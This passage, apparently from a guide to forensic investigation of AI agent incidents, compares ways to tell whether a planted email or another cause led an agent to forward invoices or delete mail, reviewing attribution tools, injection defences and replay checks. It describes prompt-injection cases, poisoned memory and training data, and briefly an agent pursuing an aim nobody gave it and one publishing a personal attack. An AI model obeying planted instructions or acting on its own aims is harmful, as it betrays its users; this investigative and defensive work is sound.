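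Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong together. For example, an agent might misread an email as a request from the user and also skip a check on the recipient. If the investigator tests each fault while holding the other in place, each looks fully responsible, and their shares of responsibility add up to two. If the other step is free to vary, neither seems to matter much. Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that might be held in place. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step scored about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91.

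Shah validated the tool only on synthetic models like these, where the right answer was known. These tests confirm that the arithmetic works, but they can't show how often the tool finds the right step in a real agent's run.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes on individual steps, but to repair failures. A language model writes up to three corrected versions of a step, and the system marks the step as causally responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. The system re-executed the later steps only where it had something to execute, such as program code. For web-browsing tasks, a model predicted the outcome instead. When people checked 30 repairs on each of two browsing benchmarks, the precision was 91% on one and 86% on the other.

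A successful repair is weak evidence about what caused the original action. In case B, replacing the deletion with "ask the user first" would save the messages whether the email or the user's request had prompted the agent. The scoring rule is also easy to satisfy by chance. If a fresh attempt would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues show that targeted changes can fix many failures, which is useful to a developer. But an investigator shouldn't read their responsibility score as a finding about an injection.

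### When either of two texts would have been enough

When two planted emails both tell the agent to forward invoices, the but-for test can wrongly rule out both as causes, because the agent may still forward the invoices when either email is removed. The remedy depends on how the second email came to affect the agent.

In one version, the agent obeys the first email and later opens the second, but does nothing more because it has already sent the invoices. In a replay without the first email, it obeys the second instead, so the invoices still go out. Sardianos and colleagues propose handling such cases by holding other events at their recorded values. In the original run, the agent did nothing in response to the second email, so the investigator holds that response fixed and removes the first email again. Now no invoices go out, and the first email counts as a cause. The report should also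 state how many other events the investigator had to hold fixed, which here is one.

In another version, both emails are in the context when the agent makes a single decision. Holding the second email at its recorded value just leaves it there, and the agent still forwards the invoices. Only removing both together reveals their role. Sardianos and colleagues compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

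ρ = (joint effect − sum of separate effects) / joint effect.

The paper designed ρ for groups of agents, but the measure also works for pieces of text. If removing either email alone has no effect and removing both lowers the forwarding rate by 82.5 points, ρ is 1, which means the emails caused the forwarding together and neither was decisive alone. If removing each email alone lowers the rate by half that amount, ρ is 0. Intermediate values are difficult to interpret because the paper does not calibrate the measure on real incidents.

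An investigator therefore needs to search the whole restored context for copies of the planted text before trusting a null result. A reply that quotes the first email would keep the instruction in the context.

### Checking the replay against the original run

All these calculations assume that the replay behaves like the original system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to check this by measuring how often a restored run agrees with a reference run when nothing has been edited, and to report the result, which they call a replay certificate.

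They tested their method of saving and restoring an agent's environment on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, at a rate set to 5% or 20%. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored snapshots had identical hashes, which would normally suggest that they were perfect copies.

| States in which the runs differed | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
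|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy, compared with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the random stream also restored, compared with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not record how far the program had got through its stream of random numbers. Every copy started from the same wrong point, so the copies matched one another but not the original. An investigator who checks a replay only by running it twice could miss this kind of error. The comparison has to include the live run or a run rebuilt from the beginning.

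The final task result never differed in these tests because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. The retries also mean that the experiment doesn't show how much such differences matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the differences change what a model-driven agent does, and in many removal tests a few extra tool failures would affect both arms equally. Their other example, from a second environment, is more worrying because an investigator could run both arms on the wrong mailbox without noticing. Copying the saved files back had no effect until they cleared a database held in memory, and the software gave no error.

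None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including those by Shah and by Bonagiri and colleagues, reported such a certificate. Shah's tool records how often a replay reproduces the original actions, but the published paper gives no figures for this rate.

After a real incident, the investigator has only one original run to compare with. The investigator can check that the restored tools return the recorded results and that the agent takes the same harmful action in a good share of the unedited runs. In case A, it did so in 34 of 40, which is reassuring. It would be better if the operator had compared live and restored test sessions before the incident, because the certificate would then be based on many runs.

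### Models that vary, and models that change

A model can give different outputs for the same input even when investigators set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One person's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

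Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and they diverged further after that. With software that makes the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but this does not guarantee the same output on different hardware or another version of the software.

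Current commercial models vary too. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, including versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, asking whether a document met a requirement. In 12 of the 14, the judgment changed for at least one of 70 prompts. Eight deployments did not accept a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying responses to 31 prompts through Anthropic's own service but only 2 through Amazon's, so an investigator should replay the run through the same service that the agent used. An open model run with batch-independent software gave the same output for each prompt every time, over 700 runs in all. These tests used single requests, but an agent makes a series of them, and a difference in one response can change what it reads next.

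In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of four repeated calls to a hosted model reproduced its original completion, although 34 of 34 did on a system they controlled. When they regenerated whole runs on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the recorded path. A removal test that relies on recorded tool results will quickly run out of them, so a simulated mailbox must be able to answer requests that the original agent never made.

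A removal test is still possible on a hosted model because it compares rates, so it can tolerate random variation that affects both arms alike. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise has a negligible effect on tokens the model is almost certain to choose or avoid, but a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise therefore affects close decisions most, and whether to delete old mail in case B may be one of them.

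Investigators should be more concerned about changes that affect only one arm. Suppose they do all the runs with the email on Monday and all the runs without it on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight. The effect of the update would look like an effect of the email. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a planning study, reduced this risk by running the methods it compared on the same day and fixing the model version where the provider allowed it. Alternating the arms run by run would reduce the risk further.

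Runs from a single session may also be less independent than they look. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that results from hosted models varied as if they came from far fewer independent draws than the number of questions, probably because server conditions affected many answers at once. If 40 runs contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval around 85% widens from 71–93% to about 54–96%. Spreading the alternating runs over several sessions makes the estimate less dependent on the conditions in any one session.

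An update between the incident and the investigation is harder to handle, because alternating the arms can't restore the old model. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered versioned model names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to a fixed snapshot. Some names point to the latest version. For example, "deepseek-chat" has stayed the same since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Suzuki found that one of Google's models gave the same judgments all day, then changed a few the next day under the same name.

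The product around a model can change as well. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4 to score a pseudo-scientific claim. On the web version, the average score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks with no documented version change, while the score through the API stayed at about 25. If the incident happened in a web product, replaying it through the API may test a different system.

Statistical tests can help detect a change in the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) treats the probabilities that a model reports for its tokens as samples and tests whether two sets come from the same distribution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes using few tokens in models that customers can reach only through requests. Either approach needs a baseline from before the change, so an operator has to collect one while everything is still working.

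### Tools with real effects and damage already done

A replay of case A with working tools would send the firm's invoices to the stranger another 34 times. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools and do not address real side effects. Mahale proposes that operators label every tool in advance, using categories that include harmless to repeat, reversible and unsafe, and that replay software refuse to run the unsafe ones. The software should record each refusal. If it silently skipped a call instead, the agent might behave differently, and the investigator would not know why.

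A stand-in for the mail tool can report that it sent a message without actually sending it. It has to give the same kind of reply in every arm. If it returned an error only when the agent tried to send an invoice, the agent might try again or look for another way to send it, and the count of harmful actions would change.

The replay also needs a backup of the inbox from before the first deletion. In case B, the inbox after the incident no longer contains the messages the agent deleted. If an investigator removes the planted email and runs the agent on this inbox, the agent will delete few messages because there is little left to delete. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the email caused the original deletions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against combining a repaired history with a damaged environment, since the agent could never have met that combination.

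A damaged environment can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the software to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the results of their own earlier attempts.

Outside systems can also change without anyone damaging them, so Mahale recommends that operators save what each tool read and when. Otherwise the replay may use different data from the original run, and the injected text would not be the only difference between them.

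### When to withhold a causal grade

A removal test can produce tidy numbers on a system that no longer resembles the one in the incident. An investigator should withhold a causal grade in the following situations:

- **The agent does not repeat the action with the text in place.** If it forwards no invoices in either arm, the test has not reproduced the incident, and the lack of a difference does not clear the email.
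- **Nobody can establish that the model is the same.** The investigator can still report how the current model responds to the text, which may help to protect other users.
- **The context or the environment is missing something that could have mattered.** In case B, for example, a gap in the agent's stored memory would be serious.
- **The measured effect is no larger than the replay's own noise.** Mahale suggests rerunning the unedited version to find out how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and reporting no effect smaller than that.

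Withholding a grade is different from grading confidence "low". On the drug-safety scale, the case would be "conditional" if the provider might still supply the old model, and "unassessable" if the model is permanently unavailable. The evidence from the logs, such as the stranger's address in case A, remains as strong as it was.

Rare actions require many runs to detect. If an agent leaks a file in 2% of runs with a planted email and in none without it, forty runs with the email would contain no leak about 45% of the time. An investigator who stopped at forty might wrongly conclude that the email did not cause the leak. With 200 runs, the chance of seeing no leak falls to about 2%.

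## How accurate are tools that trace an action to a passage

A removal test requires dozens of runs, a restored copy of the agent's state and a particular text to remove. Researchers have built tools that use the record of a run, or a few extra queries to a model, to point to the step or passage behind an action. These tools are much faster, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of case. Most published accuracy figures come from tests on errors or attacks that the researchers planted themselves.

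### Tests with a planted cause

To measure a tool's accuracy, researchers need runs where they already know the cause. They seldom know the cause of real incidents, so they plant one, let the model run, and check whether the tool identifies it. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its pipeline replays the opening steps of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only errors that turned success into failure.

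These labels come from an experiment. In several other benchmarks, the correct answer is only somebody's judgment about where the first mistake was, as *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) points out. But experimental labels can depend on which model ran the replays. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) used replays to choose where to correct an agent on a simulated shopping site. Corrections raised the reward by 0.17 when placed using the agent's own replays, and by 0.10 when placed using another model's.

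If every test run contains a planted cause, a tool that always identifies some passage as the cause is never penalized for doing so, even though in a real investigation there may be no responsible passage.

### Models that read the transcript

The simplest tool is a language model, called a judge, that reads the transcript and picks the step where the run went wrong. In the Who&When benchmark, the right step is the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best method picked that step about 14% of the time.

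Newer methods do better, especially on short runs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model list possible errors, map which steps depend on which, and estimate how correcting each possible error would change the outcome. The paper compares this method with earlier ones on Who&When's 184 runs. The table gives the average accuracy over six models.

| Method | Short runs (8.7 steps on average) | Long runs (51.6 steps on average) |
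|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole run at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Judge reads one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

Random guessing on a 52-step run would be right about 2% of the time, so DCFA does clearly better than chance, but on long runs it is wrong in about four cases out of five. It also receives the correct answer to the agent's task, and it uses a model to predict what would have happened instead of rerunning the agent. The newest of the six models was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

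Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, measured accuracies of 56% to 59% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 runs from *Who&When Pro*, each 30 steps long. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately picked the planted error in all 311 runs. Planting the errors had also left the agent's reasoning blank after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 runs.

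Judges trained on these runs learned to rely on the blanks where reasoning was missing. They were right at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the reasoning without moving the error. Judges without that training lost at most 9 points. An investigator choosing a tool by its benchmark score could easily pick one that had learned this shortcut.

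Low scores may also be partly due to the benchmarks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that judges look weak largely because benchmarks accept only one cause for each failure, when several are often plausible. The objection is fair, and it applies to case B, where either the request to tidy the inbox or the planted email could have led the agent to delete hundreds of messages. But a judge that gets credit for naming any plausible cause doesn't help an investigator choose between them.

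Even a perfect judge might not identify the email. In case A, where the agent forwarded invoices to a stranger, opening the supplier emails was part of the job, so the earliest action to correct was the forwarding, which the investigator already knew about.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to this whole approach because a reader of a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. They cite a study of 150 runs that listed poor verification as a type of failure but often found it in successful runs too. They also had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

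### Tools that score passages

For a suspected injection, it is more useful to score the passages in the context. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes passage i and measures how far the probability of the original output O falls:

s_i = P(O | all passages) − P(O | all passages except i).

This is a small removal test on a single output. The tool calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same words without the removed text, and doesn't generate anything new. Like any removal made late in a run, it can miss an instruction the agent has already copied into its notes.

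Like the but-for test, leave-one-out can miss both causes when either would have been enough. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the second season of *Andor* comes out. An injected passage instructs the model to answer "April 22, 2025", and a genuine passage states the same date, so both get low scores.

TracLLM traces an answer to specific passages by testing them in different combinations. To save time, it scores large groups of passages, keeps the groups with the highest scores, splits them and repeats until only single passages remain. In one test, it found 89% of the false passages planted in a document collection. Wang and colleagues also asked a model to cite the passages behind its answer, but injected instructions could make it cite the wrong ones.

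*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each earlier token affects a later one. Most tokens in a passage carry little useful signal, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights in each passage. Two planted passages with the same aim divide the attention between them, so it repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context, which are less likely to contain both. On the question set HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95 each, compared with 0.80 each for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

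These figures depend on the design of the test. By default, each tool had to return five passages, and the researchers had planted five for each question. In an inbox with one short planted email, at least four of the five returned passages would be innocent, and in an inbox with no planted email, all five would be.

The planted instructions were also easy to connect to the output. In the main injection tests, the instructions were to give a particular wrong answer, and an attack counted as successful if that answer appeared in the output. That answer is like the stranger's address in case A, so an investigator can learn little about case B from the results.

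Investigators can't read the attention weights of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, in its place. The scores then describe how the substitute responds to the context. If the agent's own model ignored instructions in an email that the substitute would have followed, the tool could attribute the action to the wrong passage.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, address the narrower problem of finding injected text within contaminated data. Their tool splits the data into segments, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and looks for any accompanying injected data. They report accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the tool. But PromptLocate identifies text that looks injected, whether or not the injection worked. In case B, it should flag the email even if the agent had ignored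 it.

### Causal tests of a single tool call

He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to block injections while an agent is running, but its test is also useful to investigators. It divides tool calls into two kinds:

- **Intent-supported:** the user's task justifies the call, given what the agent has done so far.
- **Observation-driven:** the call required influence from outside text beyond what the task warrants.

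An intent-supported call can still depend on outside facts. Suppose a user tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language can properly determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, but if the page causes the agent to email Carol, that call is observation-driven.

Ideally, the test would measure the "control effect" of the outside text on a call c:

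CE(c) = log P(c | original text) − log P(c | text with its facts but no power to steer).

Nobody can produce that second text exactly, so AttriGuard approximates it. It keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, has a language model rewrite the outside text, for example by turning commands into third-person statements, and then queries the agent's model again. If the agent's model produces an equivalent call, AttriGuard allows the original one. Otherwise, it blocks the original call as a likely injection.

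None of the standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in the main tests. He et al. also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and had 200 attempts at each task. These attackers succeeded on 4 of 61 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B.

These figures measure how well AttriGuard blocks attacks, not how often it attributes a call correctly. A tool that blocked every call would also stop every attack. The share of ordinary tasks completed gives some idea of how often AttriGuard raises false alarms, and this share usually changed little. But it fell by roughly 20% with Llama on travel tasks, which took up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues explain that Llama's choices varied more between the original run and the rerun, and AttriGuard sometimes mistook this variation for the effect of an injection.

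In case B, the same problem would make the result nearly random. In the removal test, the agent deleted at least 100 messages in 55% of the runs without the planted text. If rewriting the email had the same effect as removing its instruction, a single rerun would have about a 55% chance of ruling out the email as the cause and about a 45% chance of identifying it as the cause. Neither result would be accurate, because the email made deletion more likely but wasn't necessary for it.

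He et al. also left out tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". If an outsider has added an item to the list, that item can cause a harmful action that the user did, in a sense, authorise, and an investigator would have to report both facts.

*CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out to compare the influence of the user's request with that of each untrusted passage. If a passage has more influence than the request, CausalArmor treats this as a sign of injection and triggers a defence. The test could miss an instruction planted in two passages, because removing one copy leaves the other in place, as in the *Andor* example. It could also flag a harmless document that supplies a detail the user left out, such as the account number for a payment.

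### Benchmarks closer to a real investigation

Investigators need to know how a tool behaves when an injection is present but the user's request caused the action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark that can include such cases. Its more than 1,300 runs come from ordinary and adversarial tests, and cover actions that served the user's task, unsafe actions and refusals. The labelled cause can be a user's instruction, an injected tool result or something else that came before the action. A tool that identifies every suspicious passage as a cause would therefore lose points on runs where the agent did what the user asked.

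Chen and colleagues label exactly one primary cause for each run to make the labels more consistent, and for some unsafe actions they also label a chain of further steps. In case B, they would have to choose between the request and the email, even if both contributed. A language model helped to write the labels and people reviewed them, so a high score would show that a tool agrees with careful readers, not with removal tests. They tried two methods, one of them leave-one-out, and the performance of both varied widely between kinds of cases.

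Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that the source of an action can depend on what is being asked about it. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the reservation number came from the user's message. Their benchmark therefore gives the tool a question along with the run. Its 1,396 questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail, the spread of an error or the source of unsafe behaviour.

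Liu and colleagues' tool uses small open models to estimate which parts of the history matter most to the choice between the actual action and an alternative. It found the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. They state that they trace the visible history of an action, which is different from finding causes inside the model.

Investigators should ask separate questions in this way whatever tool they use. In case A, the answer to "Where did the address come from?" is clearly the planted email, but the answer to "Why did the agent forward any invoices?" might be something else, such as a standing instruction from the firm.

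### What changes when only the source changes

An agent may treat the same sentence differently depending on who seems to have written it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks and several open-weight models. They added a statement to the context and labelled its source as trusted in one version and untrusted in the other, changing nothing else. Some statements supported the correct action and others competed with it. For example, if the correct action was to exchange an item, a competing statement was an instruction to cancel the order instead.

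Changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. These rates don't measure how often untrusted text misleads an agent, because an agent that obeyed the statement under both labels would count as unchanged, and a changed action isn't necessarily wrong. Liao and colleagues built the tasks as a stress test, so the rates also don't predict how often the label would change an action in real use.

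Their other measurements better show how much untrusted text matters. On a log-odds scale, a competing statement lowered the model's support for the correct action by 2.08 when labeled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labeled "untrusted", so the untrusted label roughly halved the effect. An investigator therefore can't rule out a planted email as the cause just because the software had marked it as untrusted.

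Liao and colleagues also removed valid evidence to see whether unauthorised text would then mislead the agent. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent was right with all the evidence, wrong after losing one valid item, and right again once the competing unauthorised text was also removed. They removed all of that text together, so the result doesn't identify which piece was responsible. Deciding what counts as unauthorised was also difficult. Three outside annotators labelled part of the material using four categories, and their exact agreement was only 67%.

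### When the mix of tests looks like a finding

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a benchmark can seem to reveal a cause that its designers built in. They examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs based on 300 pairs of tasks, to learn how planted text reached the agent in successful attacks. Of the 9,199 successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% came through responses from online services and the rest through local sources such as files. An investigator might mistake this result of the benchmark's design for evidence that service responses are especially dangerous.

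In 225 of the 266 task pairs with a known route, or 84.6%, the planted text arrived through service responses. If the route made no difference, about the same share of successful attacks would have come through service responses. After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't show that either route was more dangerous.

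Comparing success rates after exposure would not have solved the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify when the agent first encountered the planted text in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others. A difference in success rates could therefore have come from the gaps in the records.

### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

Some tools give a confidence score with each cause they identify. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right. For example, findings marked "90%" should be correct about nine times in ten. Without evidence that the scores are calibrated, an investigator shouldn't report them as probabilities.

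*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a finished trace and reports a primary cause, any secondary causes and an "attribution confidence". The tool bases its confidence in each check on how well fixed rules, measures of text similarity and language-model judges agree. Comparing these methods helps to spot doubtful results, but they all use the same trace. If the trace leaves out a memory entry that contained the stranger's address, they could all agree on the wrong source.

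The published results give other reasons for caution. Nag and colleagues included a trip-planning task with no attack as a control, but AgentAudit classified the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 runs on it as "Unsafe_Compliance", its label for an agent that understands a malicious instruction and carries it out. On an email task that did contain an injection, AgentAudit gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same label and a trust score of 91 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own.

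The evaluation had 45 runs, one for each combination of five models and nine tasks, which is too few to establish calibration. Even if a tool marked 50 findings "90%" and got 45 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 79% to 96%. To establish calibration, the test cases would also have to resemble the incidents investigators expect to see.

### From planted attacks to real incidents

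Accuracy on planted errors may not carry over to failures that happen naturally. Xu and Gao tested this on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. A classifier given only the words of the current step was right on 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Each was right on 50.3% overall, so the combined score hid the difference. Some of the classifier's drop may be due to the type of task, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in agent tasks were natural.

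*AgenTracer* also offers some encouraging evidence. It describes a small model trained partly on runs with planted faults. The model beat much larger ones by up to 18% on Who&When, where the failures were not planted.

Planted attacks are less artificial than planted errors, because real attackers plant text too. The bigger problem is that researchers who plant an attack know it took place, while few of the real incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued were injections. When few cases contain an attack, most of a tool's findings could be false, as with NeuroTaint's alarms.

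Suppose a passage-scoring tool lists a true cause among its top five passages 95% of the time, and it lists the planted email in case B. Because the email is about clearing old mail and the agent deleted mail, the tool might list it 80% of the time even if it had no effect. The listing would then raise a 50% prior probability that the email mattered to only 54%. To measure the second rate, researchers would need runs in which the agent read an injection but acted for other reasons.

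Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a tool's output in place of a removal test if researchers had validated the tool on representative cases with causes confirmed by experiment, and had reported its calibration. Until a tool meets that standard, its output alone supports fairly modest findings:

| Tool output | What it supports alone | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A judge names a step | A hypothesis about where the run went wrong | Replay the run from before that step |
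| A locator finds an injected instruction | The material contains planted text | Check the logs for exposure |
| A passage tool ranks the planted email highly | "Possible", if the logs also show exposure | Run a removal test on the email |
| A tool call disappears in one rerun with the outside text rewritten | "Possible", with somewhat more weight if the agent's own model did the rerun | Repeat both versions many times |

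In case A, the address in the email already supports a higher grade than any of these outputs could. The tools are more useful when an agent has read hundreds of documents and nothing in its action points to one of them. An investigator can then start removal tests with the highest-ranked passages, but should also test some low-ranked ones in case the tool missed the cause.

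## Telling injection apart from error, misconfiguration and other causes

In the replay of case B, the agent deleted at least 100 messages in 22 of the 40 runs without the planted instruction. Something else caused those deletions, and only adding and removing the instruction doesn't identify it. An investigator therefore needs a list of rival explanations and a test for each. AI Investigations treats the type of cause as a finding of the investigation, because investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted by itself, was used as someone's tool or was attacked.

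### What each rival predicts

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven attacks or changes that can explain an incident. They add a null hypothesis, "benign but harmful behavior", in which a model works as designed and does harm without any attack. In case B, the null hypothesis is that the agent was asked to tidy, had permission to delete, and deleted. Investigators can test this hypothesis before ruling out every attack, because if it is true, the agent should delete about as often when all its inputs are clean. The 55% deletion rate without the planted instruction already makes it a strong rival to injection.

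Most of the causes on that list are attacks. The table below adds ordinary faults, several of which Ezell and colleagues describe, and applies them all to case B.

| Explanation | What the investigator should see if it is right | Test that helps to separate it from injection |
|---|---|---|
| Working model, no attack (the null hypothesis) | The agent deletes about as often with clean inputs | Remove the planted text, after checking the memory, settings and model version |
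| Ambiguous request | The deletions fit a reasonable reading of "tidy" | Keep the email, but reword the request so that it doesn't invite deletion |
| Capability error | The agent misread a message, or its tool calls don't match its plan | Correct the misread fact or faulty command and rerun |
| Instruction lost in compaction | A compaction came before the first deletion, and the summary omits the instruction | Put the instruction back into the summary and rerun |
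| Excessive permission or wrong configuration | The settings that day differed from the intended ones | Rerun with the intended settings |
| Model or prompt update | Deletions rose on the day of the update, including in inboxes without planted text | Run the old and new versions without the email |
| Poisoned memory | The agent loaded an entry that favours deletion | Remove the entry and leave the email in place |
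| Poisoned training data | The behaviour follows the model to other customers, perhaps only when a trigger phrase is present | Compare with a clean version of the model, which usually requires the provider's help |
| Harmful action the model chose | The deletions serve an aim that nobody gave the agent | Clean the context, then change the situation so that deleting no longer serves that aim |
| A person acting through the agent | A message, login or scheduled task ordered the deletions | Check the access records, then rerun without that order |

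"Capability error" covers several faults. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's visible errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The agent in case B could overlook a "keep" label, mistake old contracts for clutter, choose deletion when archiving would do, or write a filter that catches more than it intended. The last error is the easiest to recognise, because the plan might list 30 messages while the tool call removes 300. But an agent that mistakes a planted instruction for the user's wish also makes an error of understanding. In that case the error explains how the injection worked and is not a competing explanation.

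Updates tend to affect more than one user. Ezell and colleagues write that in May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Text planted in one user's files could hardly have caused that. If the operator in case B finds that deletions rose across many accounts on the day of an update, the planted email becomes a less likely explanation.

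Permission explains how the agent was able to delete, but not why it chose to. Rerunning the agent without permission can't show whether the email or the request prompted the deletion, because the agent would delete nothing in either case. A wrong setting is a rival explanation if it pushes the agent toward the action, such as a standing instruction to clear clutter without asking.

A person acting through the agent can also imitate an injection. In case A, an employee who wanted the invoices could order the agent to forward them and plant the email to make the theft look like an injection. The forwarding address would match the one in the email, since the employee chose it. Only a record of the order would expose the scheme. In other cases, it is unclear whether a person directed the agent at all. After an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Matplotlib software, nobody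 reliably identified who had deployed it, and AI Investigations lists the agent's autonomy as contested.

### Comparing the explanations side by side

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, warns against testing explanations one at a time. Analysts tend to choose the likeliest answer, look for evidence that fits it and stop when they find some. Most of that evidence usually fits other answers as well. The remedy in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has eight steps:

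1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and assumptions, including anything that should be there under some hypothesis but is missing.
3. Make a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then compare each item with every hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and set aside evidence that doesn't separate them.
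5. Judge each hypothesis mainly by the evidence against it.
6. Work out how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Say what later observations would change the conclusion.

The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, which is how well evidence distinguishes between competing explanations. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, the hundreds of missing messages in case B show that something went wrong but do little to identify the cause.

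Heuer suggests grouping hypotheses when there are more than seven. The following table has five, one per column. We assume that each cause acted alone and that the operator kept good logs with the contents shown. A dash means that the evidence fits the hypothesis and so doesn't help eliminate it.

| Evidence in case B | Planted email | Request to tidy | Instruction lost in compaction | Recent update | A person's order |
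|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted hundreds of messages | – | – | – | – | – |
| The email was in the context before the first deletion | – | – | – | – | – |
| The transcript shows no compaction before the first deletion | – | – | Rules out | – | – |
| The model's version name and standing instructions had not changed for six weeks | – | – | – | Against | – |
| A complete log of messages to the agent contains no order to delete | – | – | – | – | Against |
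| The agent deleted in 22 of 40 runs without the planted text | Against | – | – | – | Against |
| The agent deleted in 34 of 40 runs with it | – | Against | Against | Against | Against |

The first two rows eliminate nothing, so they leave the email no better supported than the request.

Every column has at least one "against" mark, so no single cause explains the whole pattern. At step 4, the investigator can add a column for the request and the email working together. This combination fits every row, because the request alone often leads to deletion and the email makes deletion more common. The two "against" marks from the replay are less certain than they look, because the difference between 22 and 34 runs has a wide interval.

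The fourth row reads "against" instead of "rules out" because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Heuer makes a similar distinction between disproved hypotheses, which positive evidence contradicts, and unproven ones, which lack support. An investigator who drops an unproven hypothesis early stops looking for evidence that might support it. Heuer's main example is deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. The employee with the planted alibi and an attacker who edits the malicious page after the attack are both examples of this. Heuer would keep such a hypothesis until somebody disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found no evidence for it.

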